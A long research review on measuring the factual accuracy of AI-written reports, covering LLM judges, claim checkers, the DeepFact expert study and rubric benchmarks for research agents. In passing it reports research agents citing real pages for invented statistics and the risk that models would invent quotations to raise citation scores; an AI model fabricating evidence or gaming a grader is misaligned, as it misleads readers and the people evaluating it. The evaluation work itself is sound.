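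The test also suits claim F1 because the level of damage is defined by the number of altered phrases, which claim F1 roughly counts. RAGAS scores fell from about 1 for A0 to about 0.2 for A4, close to the share of facts the program had left unchanged. The test does not measure whether a score reflects how serious an error is.

All the answers had between 250 and 700 characters, roughly 40 to 120 words. An error in a text that short is hard to overlook, so the results are a weak guide to reports of several thousand words. The judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind current models. The only harmless change the researchers tested was the paraphrase in A0, and they name testing others as the next step. They cite evidence that adding empty sentences to a text raises its AlignScore and MiniCheck scores. The small model in the cheaper variant does a similar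 job, so it might have the same weakness.

### What the judge can see

The judges at EURECOM had a reference answer to compare with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests how much such material matters by keeping the judge's model and instructions the same and changing only what the judge could read. Most of its tests used errors that annotators had marked in real model output. This avoids the doubt about whether planted errors are realistic, but the results again depend on the annotators.

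In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieves three passages and answers that they do not give the cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash read this answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. With the passages, it pointed out that one gives a price range per square foot. The answer's fluent, cautious wording does not reveal the mistake.

The main test on news summaries used FRANK, the collection of annotated errors by Pagnoni and colleagues. The researchers took 320 sentences that annotators had marked as wrong and 312 that they had marked as correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in the summaries under four conditions: with the summary alone, with a human-written reference summary, with the news article, and with both. It read each summary three times, and a complaint in any reading counted. The researchers measured balanced accuracy:

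Balanced accuracy = (share of wrong sentences flagged + share of correct sentences left alone) / 2

A judge that flags everything, or flags at random, gets 0.5.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision of the flags | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
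| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article lowered precision to 0.579, removing 82% of the gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than with neither.

Most errors in the table are false alarms. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and each leaves out different facts. If a generated summary correctly mentions a fact that the reference omits, a judge that relies on the reference will call the sentence unsupported. The weather discussions posed the same problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference even when it has the article, because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. They did not test that explanation directly.

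The result reverses when a question has one right answer. On 500 question-answering items, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 when it also had a passage of background knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer in place of the passage. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. Part of the reference's advantage comes from correct answers repeating it almost word for word. In a long report, a reference is therefore a reasonable check on a date or a dose but a poor guide to whether an extra sentence is false.

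The news result comes from one collection and one judge, which is no longer a leading model. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. A complaint counted if it appeared in any of three readings, which raises false alarms in every condition, so the 80% for the judge with no evidence would be lower under a majority vote. A small language model matched each complaint to a sentence. A stricter matching rule gave slightly different figures, 0.562 for the reference and 0.574 for no evidence, but didn't change their order.

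A stronger judge did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims from eleven public datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but its training could not supply the contents of a particular document.

More text did not always help, either. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the right source. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. In a separate run, giving the judge the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of the recall achieved with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. This supports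 the usual design of claim pipelines, which retrieve a few passages per claim, as long as they retrieve the right ones.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026) reached a similar conclusion after planting eight types of clinical error in the work of AI agents that work with patient records. Judges could catch errors that were not visible in the final answer only if they saw the data that the record system had returned. Showing them the agent's reasoning helped little, and models specialised in medicine were not necessarily better judges.

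### One flaw in a research report

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which are language models that search for sources, read them and write a long report. For the tests on finished reports, a language model rewrote one passage of a report to introduce a specific flaw and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators with graduate training in the field checked that the flaw was present in the new version and absent from the original, with a kappa of 0.86. This produced 200 pairs with seven types of flaw, including invented facts, wrong citations, missing evidence and poor wording.

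Each judge scored the two versions separately, on a rubric with several criteria. It passed only if it gave the original a higher score, and ties counted as failures. The table shows seven of the 14 judges. "Faithfulness" covers the 83 pairs with invented facts, wrong citations or missing evidence. In the last column, the judge scored passages instead of the whole report, which the researchers tried with only some of the models.

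| Judge | All 200 pairs | Faithfulness pairs | All pairs, passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% | 51.8% | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 43.4% | |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 44.6% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 33.7% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 37.3% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 30.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 9.6% | 34.0% |

These figures count a tie as a failure, so they do not mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. A rubric with a few whole-number scores can easily give the same total to a report of several pages and to a copy with one altered passage. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also found that scoring research reports one at a time produced many ties and some reversed orders, even between reports of clearly different quality. When it analyzed the judges' mistakes, it found that dense tables and figures often impress them, while they overlook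 whether the numbers are correct.

Some of the planted errors barely affect correctness. One changes "admits" to "admit", and a judge that scores both versions equally is arguably right. Others are serious, but catching them requires outside knowledge or the original sources. One replaces selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound. Another swaps two citation numbers, which a judge that reads only the report has little chance of catching.

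Scoring passage by passage raised accuracy by 17 points for GPT-5.4 and 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single flaw makes up a larger share of a passage than of a report. Whole-report scoring worked better for flaws that depend on context, such as drifting off topic.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports far better detection. Its researchers had their own model write a report on each of 750 research questions, then replaced three to five facts per report with plausible wrong ones, such as a different name, date or year. A judge preferred the original in 86.8% of pairs when it used a rubric that a model had written after a web-style search on the question, and in 93.9% when the rubric was built from the evidence used to write the question.

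Ties explain only a little of the difference from the earlier results. A tie counts as half a success here, so the judge must have scored the original answer higher in at least 87.7% of pairs with the better rubric and 73.6% with the other. The larger reasons are probably that each altered answer had three to five planted errors instead of one and that the rubrics were specific to each question. A rubric built from evidence contains correct facts, so the judge can also use it as a source of evidence.

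The test may still overstate how well these rubrics catch errors. A rubric had seven criteria on average, about four of them factual, while a report can contain dozens of facts. The model that wrote the reports had trained on questions and rubrics from the same pool, so its reports probably concentrate on the facts that the rubrics check. A rubric from that pool would catch fewer errors in another system's report that covered different facts.

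### Current judges and longer documents

The newest test covers judges released in the second half of 2026. Alexander (2026, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*) had language models grade data science projects, each with code and a paper of several pages. He planted one error at a time in a single project and had seven models grade every copy three times. The graders saw all the code and a record of what happened when it ran, so they had much of the evidence they needed. The table shows the average marks, in per cent, from the two strongest graders and from all seven.

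| Planted error | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | All seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Statistical model lacks an adjustment that the paper describes | 77 | 77 | 90 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 82 | 87 | 92 |
| Wrong data source named | 83 | 90 | 93 |
| Association presented as a causal effect | 85 | 86 | 93 |
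| Broken reference to a table | 84 | 93 | 95 |

Six of the seven graders gave zero for the invented data, as the grading rules required. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave every copy 100. The other errors barely changed the marks. A wrong headline result, perhaps the worst mistake a reader could meet, lowered the mark by 3 points on average, and Opus 5.5 deducted nothing for it. When Alexander had the same grader mark the same work three times, the marks differed by almost 4 points on average, so most of these drops are within the normal variation between markings.

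The rubric explains some of this. It has 26 items worth 108 points, so losing every point on a typical item lowers the score by about 4 percentage points. A grader could notice the wrong headline, say so in its comments and still take off only a point or two. The marks show that an overall score can hide a serious error, but not how often the graders missed it. The test also used only one project, and Alexander left out the strongest models of the three largest American developers because of their cost.

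Asking a model to list the errors avoids the problem of diluted marks. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine, including spelling mistakes, sentences with their meaning reversed and absurd sentences from elsewhere. Gemini 3.0 Pro was tested on 60 of these papers, which contained 180 of the errors. It found 50% when it read one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist.

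Large omissions are easier to detect. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tested two judges on 30 research reports. Deleting all the passages that answered one question lowered the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other, and hardly changed unrelated scores. The paper also included the kind of control that the EURECOM test lacked, padding the reports with 40% irrelevant text. This did not detectably raise their scores, though with 30 reports the test could only rule out gains of more than about 3 points.

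None of the studies of long documents tested a claim pipeline and a current judge on the same texts with planted errors, so nobody has shown that the pipelines' lead in EURECOM's tests holds for reports of several thousand words. A single overall score is still a weak measure, even with current judges.

Planted errors probably also make every measure look better than it is. Fox and colleagues tested the same judge on two sets of errors in clinical notes. It scored 0.939 on pairs with false statements they had planted, but only 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated for another dataset, where 0.5 is chance. Real notes also usually contain several errors, and the study did not measure how well a judge performs when errors occur together.

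## Deep research reports and the limits of expert fact-checking

In most studies so far, experts supplied the correct answers, and a metric did well if it agreed with them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested the experts by asking specialists to check AI-written reports on their own subjects, with claims whose answers were known hidden among the real ones. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

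The texts were deep research reports, the kind research agents write. They resemble literature reviews and are harder to check than biographies.

### Hundreds of claims and few citations

Expert fact-checking is slow partly because long reports contain so many claims. In *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), annotators counted about seven independent claims per paragraph. At that rate, a report of 50 paragraphs would contain about 350. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), graduate students took about ten minutes to check one sentence, even with the material the AI system had used in front of them. At that pace, 300 sentences would take 50 hours. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that one difficult claim could take hours to check, because the evidence was scattered over several technical papers.

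A report can also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. One report in the DeepFact study, about an injection that prevents HIV infection, stated that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred the injection to daily pills. It cited a press release from the manufacturer that concerns the same drug but doesn't mention PILLAR or any preference rate. Other trials had found similar rates, so a quick search for the number could have seemed to confirm the claim.

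Most sentences in AI-generated reports have no citation. *DeepSurvey* (2026) counted 0.25 to 0.31 citations per sentence in literature surveys by three AI systems, so at least two-thirds of the sentences had none. Revision can also remove citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports from one system, Sonar, had no citations after the system reflected on its drafts and rewrote them.

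A checker that looks only at cited sentences therefore skips most of the report. Han and colleagues recover some of the rest by tracing each uncited sentence to the earlier ones it depends on. In their example, a report states, with a citation, that multi-junction solar cells reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials but has no citation, so the program checks it against the previous sentence's source. The program finds no source for a later claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, and does not check it.

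Even when a sentence has a citation, the source often doesn't support it. Hirsch and colleagues tested the top three systems in a May 2026 ranking of open-source research agents. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Despite its name, this measure is closer to claim precision. They then traced each failure to its cause. Some sentences were hallucinations, with no basis in what the agent had read. Others matched what the agent had read but had a missing or incomplete citation.

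| System | Sentences their citations support | Hallucinations among the errors | Implied share of hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it multiplies the share of unsupported sentences by the share of errors that were hallucinations. MS-Agent has less than half of AI-Q's citation recall but probably invents less. Part of its trouble is that it sometimes cites its own internal notes instead of the sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, repeatedly cited real pages for statistics it had invented.

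An LLM judge produced these figures, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. The annotators agreed well with one another before arbitration (a kappa of 0.71), and far more than the meteorologists who compared forecasts did.

Citations also often support a claim only in part. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers in AI answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. With a second judge model, the share of unsupported claims was 10.6%.

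A claim can be true even if its citation is wrong, and an accurately cited claim can be false because the source is outdated. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore gives each claim one label for whether the cited source supports it and another for whether all the available evidence does. It does not count an unretrievable page as a contradiction. Huang and colleagues checked claims against the scientific literature as a whole rather than just the cited sources.

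### Five specialists and 143 hidden claims

The specialists were doctoral students who had each published in the field they checked. The researchers excluded professors because, in the pilot, senior people had often paid less attention to small details. Each student wrote six research questions, and three AI systems (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source agent) each answered two of them. From the six reports, the student picked the three they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The main test uses 15 reports in five fields, including control theory and public health, which implies five specialists.

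Each specialist labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. A sentence with even one wrong detail counted as unsupported. The researchers favoured sentences that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged. This focused the review on sentences where errors matter, but the sample cannot be used to estimate how often an average sentence is wrong.

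Nearly a quarter of the sentences had known answers. Some of these were real sentences from the reports that the researchers had corrupted with the kinds of mistakes research agents made in the pilot. According to one original sentence, a study of 245 Duolingo users had linked persistence to better listening scores, with motivation and age also playing a part. The corrupted version made persistence the main factor and gave the other two little influence. Another corruption changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in farm soil from about one per 1,000 bacteria to one per 300, and a third swapped the findings of two cited papers.

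For the true statements, the researchers picked narrow ones with a citation. A language model confirmed that the source supported each statement, and a person checked the result. The specialists knew about the test and knew they had to pass it to receive full pay.

When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers. So most of their mistakes were probably oversights rather than differences of opinion, although people are likely to agree that something is an error when they have just seen how it was planted.

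Limited time may explain many of the oversights. The project took a little over 400 hours for 944 claims, including 323 that the researchers' own team checked. That averages about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of checking, and some claims needed hours.

### What the ratio does to the 60.8%

The researchers aimed for one true claim to every four corrupted ones, but the test set ended up with 23 true claims and 120 corrupted ones. A person who labelled everything "unsupported" would therefore have scored 84%. The specialists scored well below that, at 60.8% (87 of 143), so they accepted many corrupted claims.

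The total also means that they missed between 27% and 47% of the 120 corrupted claims. They caught 64 (53%) if they accepted all 23 true claims, and 87 (73%) if they rejected all 23.

The specialists' score would be different on a more typical mix of sentences. Without the corrupted claims, 27% of the test sentences were unsupported. On that mix, a specialist who accepted every true sentence and caught 53% of the false ones would be right about 87% of the time. The 60.8% score therefore mainly measures how well the specialists notice errors, and it does not mean that 39% of their ordinary labels were wrong.

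The measure is also imprecise. With 143 claims, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and it is probably wider because only five people did the checking.

### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark with one-time expert labels is unreliable for this kind of text. Their alternative, audit-then-score, lets a model challenge the labels before anyone scores the model against them:

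1. Experts label the claims, which gives the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, the challenger, checks the same claims and writes a reason for each verdict.
3. Where its verdict differs from the benchmark's, the model submits its evidence.
4. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and accepts the change only if the model's case is stronger.
5. The researchers update the benchmark and score the model against the new version.

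The five specialists acted as auditors in three rounds, each with a stronger challenger. They did not know how good each model was, and the researchers warned them that both the model and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. The hidden claims were still in the set, so the researchers could track how many labels were right.

| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims labelled correctly | Test claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
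|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose research agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own claim checker. The audits took about half as long as the original labelling. Several of the researchers work at Amazon, and *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science article on the project, attributes the time saved to the easier task. Someone labelling from scratch has to find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor only has to compare two arguments.

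The first audit shows how the specialists used the model's advice. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Specialist's first label | Model's label | Hidden claims | Labelled correctly after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Specialists corrected a mistake after seeing a correct model's evidence on 32 of the 143 hidden claims (22.4%), and abandoned a correct label after seeing a wrong model's evidence on 4 (2.8%). These shares depend on how often each situation came up. Specialists switched in 80% of the cases where only the model was initially right, and in 17% of the cases where only the specialist was.

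The later scores are also hard to interpret because 84% of the hidden claims were corrupted. If the specialists had become more suspicious with each round and rejected more claims without judging them any better, their score would still have risen. The 80.4% after the first audit is lower than the score for rejecting everything. The final 90.9%, or 130 claims, is higher, so the specialists must have accepted at least ten of the 23 true claims, but they could have rejected the other 13. Separate scores for true and corrupted claims would show whether the specialists got better at telling them apart.

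The experiment also had no comparison group. The specialists returned to the same claims up to three times, so some of the gain could have come from the extra time and attention. A group that rechecked its own labels without a model would show how much of it did.

Huang and colleagues tried versions of the procedure with less auditing or stricter rules. If the auditors had settled only a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy would have been 89.5%, and with a quarter it would have been 76.2%. Requiring a second, automatic auditor to agree with each change gave 90.2%. Models could also do the auditing. When one agent settled the disputes between its own labels and another agent's, the result was better than the audited agent's labels alone for every pair tested.

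### Seven checkers on the same claims

Huang and colleagues used the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, to compare automatic checkers. They merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into one label, "unsupported". In the table, precision is the share of the claims a checker accepted that the benchmark labels supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepted. The first row is calculated from the other rows, which imply that about 61% of the test claims are supported.

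| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every claim | none | about 61% | about 61% | 100% | none |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
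| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | not given |

SAFE and VeriScore, the claim-checking pipelines for biographies and open-ended answers, compare individual claims with search results. FIRE works similarly but can search again when its confidence is low. All three were less accurate than a rule that accepts every claim.

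These checkers mostly err by rejecting true claims. Like most claim pipelines, they read only search-engine snippets, and a single snippet rarely matches a sentence in a research report. The support may lie in a methods section, a table or a comparison of several papers. The claims they accept tend to have a close match and so are more often true, which makes their precision higher than their recall. Their precision is high only relative to their recall, since accepting every claim would already give 61% precision.

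Part of the low recall comes from the scoring. These pipelines split a sentence into several claims, and the researchers counted the sentence as supported only if every claim passed. If a checker correctly accepts 80% of true claims, a true sentence with four claims has only a 41% chance of passing (0.8 to the fourth power), which is about SAFE's recall. Amatya and colleagues also found in their audit that many of VeriScore's rejections were wrong even without this rule, so the rule probably adds to an existing problem.

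GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the DeepFact team turned into a checker, makes the opposite mistake. It accepts nearly every true claim, but its precision and recall imply that it also accepts more than three-quarters of the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues think it relies on sources on the right topic without checking the details. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim but did not make it more accurate.

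DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means. It then plans searches, collects up to 40 sources and has a smaller model summarise them. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out, then either gives a verdict or searches again. This lets it reject a claim when a source covers the right subject but reports a different number. When it ran on GPT-4.1, it still accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims. In one case, a report described single-step questions as "multi-hop", meaning that they need several steps of reasoning. The checker confirmed the rest of the sentence but missed this error.

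*DREAM* (2026) also argues that checkers should do their own research, because a checker needs the same abilities as the system it evaluates. Its evaluator is an agent with search tools. In controlled tests, this evaluator was more sensitive to false and outdated content than existing benchmarks.

DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims costs about $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces this to about $63 but lowers accuracy by seven points. Han and colleagues score an entire report for $0.50 to $1.00, but they compare its claims only with the sources that the report cites.

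### A checker scored on labels it helped revise

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the second and third audits, using the same two models that appear in the table. When a specialist accepted its argument, the benchmark's label moved towards its verdict. The wrong label usually stayed in place if DeepFact-Eval and a specialist made the same mistake, and that mistake now counts as a correct answer.

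Under the audit-then-score rules, each new model may dispute labels before the researchers score it. Huang and colleagues skipped this step for the competing checkers in the table because none of them did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. That result does support DeepFact-Eval, since the audits could not change the known answers to those claims. But the hidden claims make up less than a quarter of the test set, and DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead over GPT-Researcher was measured on the whole set. The researchers' confidence interval for the lead, about 7 to 23 points, accounts for the small number of reports but not for the advantage DeepFact-Eval had in being able to dispute labels.

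The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on datasets it had not helped to label. On SciFact, a set of claims about scientific abstracts, it matched 159 of 188 labels, or 84.6%. After examining the 29 disagreements, the researchers raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. In 12 of the 29, the dataset's own evidence did not support its label. For the other 17, experts compared the arguments without knowing which side had made them. They could settle ten, six of them in the dataset's favor. Nobody examined the 159 agreements in the same way, so the review could raise the estimate but not lower it.

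Auditing only the disagreements also does not correct mistakes that the specialist and the model share. In the first audit, both were wrong on 16 hidden claims, and all 16 labels stayed wrong. Stronger models in the later rounds reduced total wrong labels from 28 to 13. But all three challengers ran on OpenAI models, and models from one developer may miss the same errors.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows why agreement among models is weak evidence that a benchmark's official answer is wrong. It examined questions in cybersecurity benchmarks where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the official answer was different. GPT-5.4 compared these questions with authoritative sources and confirmed an official mistake in only 23.8% of the checked cases. Human annotators upheld 46 of 50 of its decisions. An auditor who trusted the majority would therefore have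 made the benchmark less accurate.

This matters for DeepFact-Bench because Huang and colleagues plan to leave most future audits to models. They will bring experts back for periodic checks and whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels, and they will keep using the hidden claims to detect a decline. Those claims are a limited safeguard because they contain the kinds of mistakes the researchers thought to plant, mostly in single sentences. Experts and models could both miss some kinds of real errors and still do well on the hidden claims.

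The benchmark is also small for the conclusions that depend on it. It has 20 reports, five of them on computer science and set aside for development. Each of the 15 test reports had only one specialist judge, because the researchers had found that second readers from neighbouring fields tended to defer to the first. The specialists' labels can therefore be checked only against their own earlier answers. When they judged the claims again a month later, with all the models' arguments in view, they gave the same label to 92.7% of the ordinary claims.

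No independent replication of the expert study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A stronger version of the study would assign two specialists to each report, use equal numbers of true and corrupted claims, and include a group that rechecks its labels without help from a model.

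## Research answers ranked by experts and graded by LLM judges

DeepFact-Eval costs more than a dollar per claim, and its verdicts don't show whether a report answers the question or leaves something out. Many benchmarks for research agents therefore use an LLM judge to grade the whole report against a rubric. To validate the judge, researchers often ask experts which of two reports they prefer and count how often the judge picks the same one.

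The Allen Institute for AI has studied this practice on its own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. The benchmark, described in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 computer science questions that people had typed into a public tool for asking about scientific literature. Research agents answer each question with a cited report, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades it.

### Four grades for one report

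The final score is the average of four measures:

- **Answer recall** is the share of the expected points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance** is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their claim at least partly.
- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

A language model compiles the expected points from ten systems' own answers to the question. It lists the points presented as necessary in each answer, merges similar ones and marks each as critical or valuable. The judge then scores a report 0, 1 or 2 on each point, and critical points count double.

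Suppose a rubric has four critical points and six valuable ones, for a total weight of 14. A report that fully covers three critical points and two valuable ones, and half covers the fourth critical point, has an answer recall of 9/14, or 0.64. If nine of its ten paragraphs are on topic, its relevance is 0.90. Suppose it also makes four claims:

| Evidence for the claim | Citation precision | Citation recall |
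|---|---|---|
| A quoted passage supports the whole claim | 1 | 1 |
| Only the source's title is available, and it fits the claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A quoted passage supports half of the claim | 1 | 0 |
| No citation | not counted | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.83** | **0.38** |

The report's final score is 0.69. Half of that score comes from answer recall and relevance, which have little to do with factual correctness. A report that covers every expected point and stays on topic can score well on both even if its numbers are wrong, because the judge has no evidence to check them against. The rubric includes example details for each point, but a model copied these from the systems' answers. A report with perfect answer recall and relevance would score 0.50 even if its citations supported none of its claims.

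Building the rubric from the systems' own answers also favours those systems. When Bragg and colleagues rebuilt the rubrics without one system's answers, three of the five systems they tested this way lost an average of 2.5 points on answer recall. When they built the rubrics from only four systems' answers, the average loss was 5 points.

### What a supported citation proves

The two citation measures check only whether a claim agrees with its source, which may itself be wrong.

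The system under test supplies the quotations, and the judge does not check whether the quoted paper exists or contains the quoted words. Bragg and colleagues kept the quotations from systems with search tools but discarded those from models that could not search the literature, since such models would probably have invented quotations and scored higher for it.

Citation precision does not cover uncited claims. Citation recall gives them zero, whether they are true or false, with two exceptions. Under its instructions, the judge skips sentences with general introductory information and assumes that neighbouring sentences can share a citation. A false statement in an introduction can therefore go unchecked.

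The judge also accepts too many claims. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had 15 researchers in AI and language processing assess 80 claims from the reports, using the same citations and excerpts as the judge. The researchers agreed with the judge on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of claims, and on whether a citation helped at all for 75% of citations. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, or about 21 claims, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. The reverse happened for about four claims. If the researchers were right, the judge overstated citation recall on this sample by about 22 percentage points.

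### Experts who agree 55% of the time

Hwang and colleagues' main test compared the judge's scores with expert preferences. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, for an average of $31 an hour. For each of 200 questions, two experts ranked the same three reports, with ties allowed. The reports came from six systems. Each set of three reports gave three pairs to compare, for a total of 600.

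The experts chose the same outcome on 55.0% of report pairs, and the judge's final score matched an expert's choice on 51.6%. Guessing would match about a third of the time, since a pair has three possible outcomes (either report wins, or they tie).

Ties explain many of the disagreements. The paper reports that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% if they get half credit when one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. But agreement was 55.0% without partial credit, and half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The researchers probably gave full credit for disagreements involving a tie, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

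The table shows how the judge's scores relate to the experts' rankings, using Kendall's tau for the correlations.

| | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matches the expert's choice | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Report-level correlation | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| System-level correlation | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System-level correlation without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Elicit is a commercial research assistant that the judge ranked much higher than the experts did:

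| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Asta Scholar QA, small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting every report to the same format made Elicit's reports harder to read. That is a plausible reason to leave Elicit out, but they did so after seeing the results. Removing the system on which two rankings differ most nearly always raises the correlation, so the 0.70 is a best case.

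Six systems also form only 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes the correlation by 0.13. The correlation calculated from the ranks in the table is 0.47, or 0.80 without Elicit, matching the figures Bragg and colleagues published earlier. The later study's 0.40 and 0.70 may be averages over its two sets of 100 questions. The Allen Institute built both the benchmark and the two systems that the experts ranked highest, although the experts did not use the benchmark's scores.

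Agreement depends heavily on which systems are in the test. On pairs from the best and worst of three clearly different systems, the experts agreed with one another 73.1% of the time and the judge agreed with them 83.7% of the time. On pairs from the two best systems, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. Validation studies are therefore hard to compare, because a study with more varied systems will tend to report higher agreement. Among the other benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues list, reported agreement between judge and experts ranges from 50% to 75%. The judge is also least reliable for choosing between two good systems, which is when a developer most needs it.

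None of these figures measures how well the judge detects false statements. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on three reports. That is about 15 minutes per report, less than the DeepFact specialists spent on an average claim. The experts' preferences therefore probably reflect organisation, coverage and visible citations more than accuracy.

### When experts use the judge's criteria

An expert who prefers a report for its clear writing will disagree with an LLM judge that grades citations, even if the judge grades them perfectly. Hwang and colleagues therefore had experts also score each report on the benchmark's four measures. Experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated on a five-point scale how much of the expected answer the report covered, and checked the citations of five to eight central claims. The scoring took about 90 minutes for three reports.

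The study used two levels of expertise. In the "near-expert" setting, four experts each chose five benchmark questions in or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. The table shows how often the judge's scores matched the experts' overall preferences and how often they matched the experts' scores on the same measure.

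| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same measure | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

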